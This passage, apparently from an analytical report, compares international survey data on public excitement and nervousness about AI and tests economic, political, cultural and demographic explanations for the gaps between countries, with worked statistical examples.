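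Answers about worry can also differ from answers about prediction. The International Social Survey Programme, a long-running academic collaboration, asked people in 29 countries how worried they were that machines, computer programmes and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026), a report from the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, puts the average share who were worried at about 60%. Finland was near the low end at 43% and the Philippines near the high end at 82%. Filipinos may well worry about losing jobs to AI without being confident that it will happen.

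The Philippine figure is also a reason not to treat Ipsos' results for emerging Asia as typical of the whole region. The Philippines had the highest concern on all three questions that Bautista and colleagues analysed, including riding in a driverless car and being operated on by a robot. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than average with both. Acquiescence is unlikely to explain this, because respondents rated their worry or comfort on a scale instead of agreeing with a statement.

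Americans were 8 points above the average on jobs and also more uneasy than average about driverless cars, but close to average on robotic surgery. This supports Ipsos' finding that Americans are nervous about AI, though their nervousness depends on what the AI is doing.

### How much depends on the country

Bautista and colleagues also calculated that only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes lies between countries, with the rest among people living in the same country. Knowing that someone is Finnish or Filipino therefore helps only a little in guessing their answer.

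Countries can differ widely even when most of the variation in answers is within them. Suppose a survey interviews equal numbers of people in two places, where 77% and 35% are excited, Ipsos' averages for emerging Asia and the Anglosphere. Overall, 56% would be excited, and the total variance of a yes-or-no answer would be 0.56 × 0.44, or about 0.246. Each place is 21 points from the overall figure, so the variance between places would be 0.21², or about 0.044, which is 18% of the total. The other 82% would be within the two places, despite the 42-point gap. For nervousness, with averages of 65% and 52%, the variance between places would be less than 2% of the total.

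The NORC report used a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, in which the usual formula is

share between countries = u ÷ (u + 3.29)

where u is the variance between countries in log-odds (the logarithm of the number of worried people divided by the number who are not), and 3.29 is the fixed variance that the model assigns to individuals. A share of 5% to 7% means that u is between about 0.17 and 0.25. With an average of 60% worried, roughly two-thirds of countries would then fall between 50% and 70%. A government or company comparing two countries could easily find a 20-point gap, while a designer trying to predict how one customer feels would gain little from knowing that customer's nationality.

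The 5% to 7% figure doesn't apply directly to the Ipsos survey, which covers different questions and a different set of countries. Of the 29 countries, only India counts as emerging Asia in this report. If China, Indonesia and Thailand differ from the rest as much as Ipsos' results suggest, including them could raise the share of variation that lies between countries.

Timing also affects the comparison. The national teams collected their data between late 2022 and early 2026, with the American interviews in 2024. Nervousness rose sharply after ChatGPT came out, so a country surveyed in late 2022 might look calmer than one surveyed in 2025 even if opinion in the two had always been the same.

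## Testing the explanations for the gap

Excitement is 42 points higher in emerging Asia than in the Anglosphere, and nervousness is 17 points higher in the Anglosphere than in continental Western Europe. A cause that explains one gap may not explain the other. The correlations and other calculations below are the author's own unless attributed to a named source.

### Expected economic gain

Ipsos' main explanation is economic. The most excited countries tend to be those where most people think AI will benefit their economy, so Carmichael (2025) wrote in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* that "excitement seems tied to economic outlooks". *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson's GZERO Media article on a 15-country poll by the British firm Public First, similarly links optimism in developing countries to hopes of growth and wider opportunity.

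| Country, 2026 | Expect AI to improve the country's economy (%) | Excited share (%) | Nervous share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 77 | 83 | 40 |
| India | 65 | 79 | 63 |
| Indonesia | 38 | 76 | 43 |
| United States | 24 | 33 | 64 |
| Great Britain | 18 | 29 | 62 |
| Canada | 14 | 26 | 67 |

Across the 32 countries, expectations about AI's effect on the economy correlate at about 0.85 with the share of people excited about AI and about −0.15 with the share nervous about it. Squaring these correlations shows that expectations share about 72% of their variation with excitement and 2% with nervousness. For example, Indians are far more hopeful than Americans about what AI will do for their economy, but almost exactly as nervous.

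Indonesia fits badly even on excitement. A straight line fitted to the other five countries in the table would put the share of Indonesians who are excited at about 48%, 28 points below the actual figure. Many Indonesians must be excited for some other reason. Personal convenience is a weak candidate, because Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 more than 60% of people in Southeast Asian countries expected AI to save them time, not far above the 30-country average of 56%.

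The correlation of 0.85 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both questions are about AI. Someone who likes AI will probably say both that it is exciting and that it will help the economy, even if neither belief causes the other. A better test would measure economic outlook with a question that doesn't mention AI. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four democracies, comes closest to this. It describes Britain as highly pessimistic about the economy and connects this with low hopes for AI, which only 14% of Britons expect to benefit ordinary citizens economically. That fits the economic explanation, but evidence from one country isn't enough to establish it.

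National income doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. Economics Observatory, a British site that explains economic research, compared Ipsos data with income per person, adjusted for local prices. In every country below about $36,000, roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile, people expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. Richer countries, except Singapore, were more cautious. The site also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries that found less optimism about AI's economic impact in more developed countries. Its proposed reasons are that poorer countries can use AI to modernise and make up for missing skills, that workers in richer countries know more about the risks, and that generative AI automates service work, which richer countries do more of.

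Those reasons are plausible but hard to test, and South Korea is hard to reconcile with any of them because it is rich and 74% of its respondents are excited. Income doesn't help explain the gap in nervousness either, since Britain, France and Germany are about equally rich but differ by up to 21 points.

### Trust in government and type of government

People who trust their government to regulate AI have less reason to be nervous about it, but countries with higher trust are not always less nervous. According to Stanford HAI, 31% of Americans had that trust in 2025, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the share was 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. The United States and Indonesia fit this explanation, with 64% and 43% of people nervous about AI. But 58% of people are nervous in Singapore, which has the highest trust of all, and only 31% are nervous in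 Japan, where trust is low.

Research on individuals gives some support to trust as an explanation. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analysed a Pew telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, carried out just before the pandemic. It combined trust in the national government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders into one score. This score was associated with whether people thought AI was good for society. The association was fairly consistent across the 20 economies, but the effect was small, as were the effects of age, education, religion and science news. All these factors, together with the economy people lived in, accounted for 14% to 19% of the variation in opinion.

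Flanders and Nungsari (2026) argue in *Conditional Values* that distrust can also work in AI's favour, because people who think officials are corrupt or biased may welcome a machine as a cleaner alternative. They used data from the World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 countries whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They could not test the idea because the survey didn't ask whether people wanted AI to replace an institution. After controlling for other answers, though, they found that people with more confidence in government than their compatriots were sometimes less likely to view AI favourably.

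Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared average attitudes in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. More democratic countries were less accepting of AI. They suggest that people used to opaque decisions by those in power may demand less explanation from a machine. When they controlled for democracy, the extra acceptance found in emerging economies shrank by 35% to 40%.

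Controlling for other national characteristics made the association much weaker. With no controls, each extra point on the democracy index went with 0.133 points less acceptance. With controls for income, age, sex, education and AI literacy, the figure fell to 0.046, so a five-point difference in democracy corresponds to about a quarter of a point less acceptance. Leaving out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt did not eliminate the association, nor did using democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom.

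Democracy may therefore explain a little of the excitement gap, if excitement follows the same pattern as acceptance. It can't explain the difference between South Korea and Japan, which are both democracies, and it is unlikely to explain why the English-speaking countries are more nervous than Western Europe, which is also democratic.

### The wish to change or protect the status quo

Ipsos suggested in 2026 that attitudes to AI reflect attitudes to change. On this view, people see AI as a way to change their country in places where they want it to be different, and as a threat where they want to keep what they have. Unlike the economic explanation, this one would explain both excitement and nervousness.

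The broad pattern fits this explanation, since excitement is highest in fast-growing Asian economies and lowest in long-established rich ones. But the explanation is meant to account for this pattern, so the pattern can't also be used to test it. A proper test needs a separate measure of how content people are with the way things are.

The little evidence of that kind suggests the opposite. *What is Work For?* found that Danish workers were the most satisfied with their jobs of the four countries, at 82%, and the least afraid that AI would replace them. The British are gloomy about both their economy and AI. If discontent made people welcome AI, Britain should be keener on it than Denmark. A defender of the theory could reply, perhaps rightly, that people with little security may dislike the present and still dread losing what they have. But if discontent can produce both hope and fear, the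 theory no longer predicts which countries will be nervous.

### Fear for one's own job

If people were nervous about AI because they expected to lose their own jobs, nervousness should be highest where most workers expect AI to replace them. Ipsos found nearly the reverse. In Thailand, 64% think AI is likely to replace their current job, as do 60% in Malaysia and 56% in Indonesia, compared with 25% in the United States and 20% in Canada. Thailand's nervous share of 61% fits this explanation, but Indonesia's 43% and Canada's 67% do not.

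People can evidently expect AI to replace them without dreading it. Ipsos reported in 2023 that workers were much more likely to expect disruption from AI if they were young or made decisions at work. These workers may be confident of finding a better job. Internet-connected samples probably also include more office workers whose tasks AI can already do, which would raise the share of Asian respondents who expect to be replaced.

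Worry about the job market as a whole fits the nervousness in English-speaking countries better. In New Zealand, according to Ipsos, 58% expect AI to make the job market worse and 65% are nervous. South Korea is again an exception, because South Koreans were as likely as Australians to expect fewer jobs in Pew's 2026 survey, but the share who are nervous is 27 points lower in South Korea.

People may also fear AI in jobs they don't hold. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* describes research by Mengchen Dong and colleagues that links fear of AI to a mismatch between what people expect of an occupation and what AI seems able to offer. A patient who wants a doctor to listen with sympathy might be nervous about an AI doctor while feeling secure in their own job. If expectations of doctors or managers differ between countries, nervousness could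 too. This might help explain why Canadians are nervous without expecting AI to replace them, but the explanation needs evidence that people in English-speaking countries have unusually demanding expectations.

### Use, familiarity and age

Using AI may make people more positive about it. Stanford HAI cites a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG in which more than 80% of employees in India and China said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. But Stanford HAI also reports that adoption across whole populations rises with national income, which would mean lower adoption in most of the excited countries. Both findings can be right, because online samples of employees in poorer countries leave out many of the people who don't use AI.

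Differences in AI use also don't explain the gap well within Europe. Economics Observatory quotes Microsoft estimates that under 30% of people use AI tools in Denmark, around 35% in Britain and over 60% in Singapore. Danes use AI no more than Britons, yet YouGov found them much more likely to expect its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks. Singaporeans use AI far more than Britons but are almost as nervous about it.

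Awareness of AI is a simpler measure of familiarity, and it is higher where excitement is lower. Pew Research Center found that around half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and Japan had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India. Greater awareness might explain why people in rich countries worry more, but it can't explain why Americans are more nervous than the French and Germans, and twice as nervous as the Japanese, when awareness is similar in all four countries.

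Countries where people rate their own knowledge of AI more highly also tend to be more enthusiastic about it. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports less AI training and literacy in advanced economies than in emerging ones. Kiss and Rosa-García analysed the same data and found that democracy alone accounted for 49% of the variation in acceptance between countries, while democracy and three measures of AI literacy together accounted for 88%. The reason for this large increase is unclear. Training may make people more accepting, or people who like AI may seek training. Respondents who tend to agree with survey statements may also rate their own knowledge generously.

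The effect of age is easier to estimate because surveys have measured the differences between age groups. Economics Observatory notes that in Pew's 2025 survey, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI in every country. The gap was 15 points in Britain (46% against 31%) and 41 points in Greece (59% against 18%). If one country's share of people aged 50 and over were 20 percentage points higher than another's, and its share under 35 were 20 points lower, Britain's age gap would make its concern 0.20 × 15 = 3 points higher. Greece's would make it about 8 points higher.

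Those effects are modest compared with a 42-point gap in excitement, although Pew and Ipsos asked different questions. The Melbourne and KPMG survey provides more direct evidence: according to Stanford HAI, its differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. Age structure also can't explain why Japan, with its ageing population, is so calm.

### Culture and shared language

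"Asian culture" is too broad to be a single cause. Japan and South Korea are both rich and are neighbours, but 47% of respondents are excited in Japan and 74% in South Korea. In the NORC report, respondents in the Philippines were the most worried of any country. High excitement also isn't confined to Asia. In the Ipsos data, the average excited share is 64% in Asia-Pacific, 56% in Latin America, 39% in Europe and 29% in North America. Latin America also has the lowest share of nervous respondents of the four regions, at 47%.

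Kiss and Rosa-García added a more precise measure of culture to their analysis, an index that ranks countries from collectivist, where people put the group first, to individualist. They found little evidence that including it changed the link between democracy and attitudes to AI. Many countries had no score, and the missing ones were not a random selection, so the analysis had only a limited ability to detect an effect of culture.

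*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) asked German and Chinese participants how likely various AI developments were over the next ten years, with positive scores meaning likely and negative scores unlikely. The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall expectations, but they disagreed on particular subjects. The Germans thought AI would favour certain groups (+63, compared with −23 among the Chinese), and the Chinese thought it would improve relationships (+38, compared with −15 among the Germans). If such beliefs are behind the gap, people who say they are nervous may be worried about unfair treatment in one country and about something quite different in another.

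Flanders and Nungsari offer the widest test of values. They grouped countries by people's answers on religion, family, authority and similar subjects, but not AI. The United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore and Thailand were grouped together as secular countries with liberal views on personal choice. In Ipsos' survey, 77% of respondents in Thailand were excited about AI, compared with 26% in Canada. Broad values therefore can't explain much of that difference, though Ipsos' connected Thai sample may exaggerate it.

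Another possible cause is that people across the Anglosphere pick up the same fears from the same English-language media. No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tested this. The nearest evidence compares China and the United States, which differ in much besides language. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites work by Curran, Sun and Hong on 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about the Go match between the computer program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The Chinese articles more often portrayed AlphaGo as unthreatening. The sample is tiny, and the comparison can't show whether newspapers shape their readers' opinions or reflect them.

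The idea that media coverage causes the gap is worth testing because few others could explain why English-speaking countries are more nervous than equally rich and democratic neighbours. French- and English-speaking Canadians would make a good comparison because they share a government and an economy but largely follow different media. But coverage of ChatGPT can't be the original cause, since the gap in nervousness is older than ChatGPT.

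### Why country averages cannot separate the causes

Most of these explanations divide the countries into the same two groups. Compared with the English-speaking countries, emerging Asia is poorer and younger, has heard less about AI and expects more economic benefit from it, and its Ipsos samples represent the more connected part of the population. Any of these differences will correlate with excitement about AI, even if it doesn't cause it.

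Statistical controls help only when the proposed causes vary separately. If income and democracy correlated at 0.8 across the 32 countries, only 36% (1 − 0.8²) of the variation in each would be independent of the other. The 32 countries would then give about as precise an estimate of their separate effects as 12 countries in which the two were unrelated. Kiss and Rosa-García warn that even with 47 countries, they can use only a limited number of controls. Their fullest model has 11 explanatory variables, so fitting it to Ipsos' data would leave fewer than three countries per variable.

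The correlations are also uncertain because they are based on only 32 countries. If those countries were a random sample, a correlation of −0.15 between economic expectations and nervousness would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.47 to +0.21, so a moderate link is still possible. The true uncertainty is greater, because countries such as Canada and the United States are too similar to count as fully independent tests.

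Even a strong correlation across countries may not hold among the people within them. Ipsos found in 2023 that optimism was higher in the Global South than in high-income countries, but it was also higher among people with more education. A reader who saw only the country averages might conclude that schooling makes people pessimistic, which is the opposite of the pattern among individuals.

The same reversal can happen with awareness. In a hypothetical rich country, half the people have heard a lot about AI, and 20% of them are excited, compared with 10% of everyone else, so 15% are excited overall. In a hypothetical poorer country, only 14% have heard a lot, and 30% of them are excited, compared with 15% of the rest, so about 17% are excited overall. In both countries, people who have heard a lot are twice as likely to be excited, yet excitement is more common in the country where fewer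 people have heard a lot.

Flanders and Nungsari found that believing science and technology make the world better was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI across their whole sample, and was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries. But the group of countries with the least faith in science (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) had the highest average share of favourable answers, at 66% of those who gave a view.
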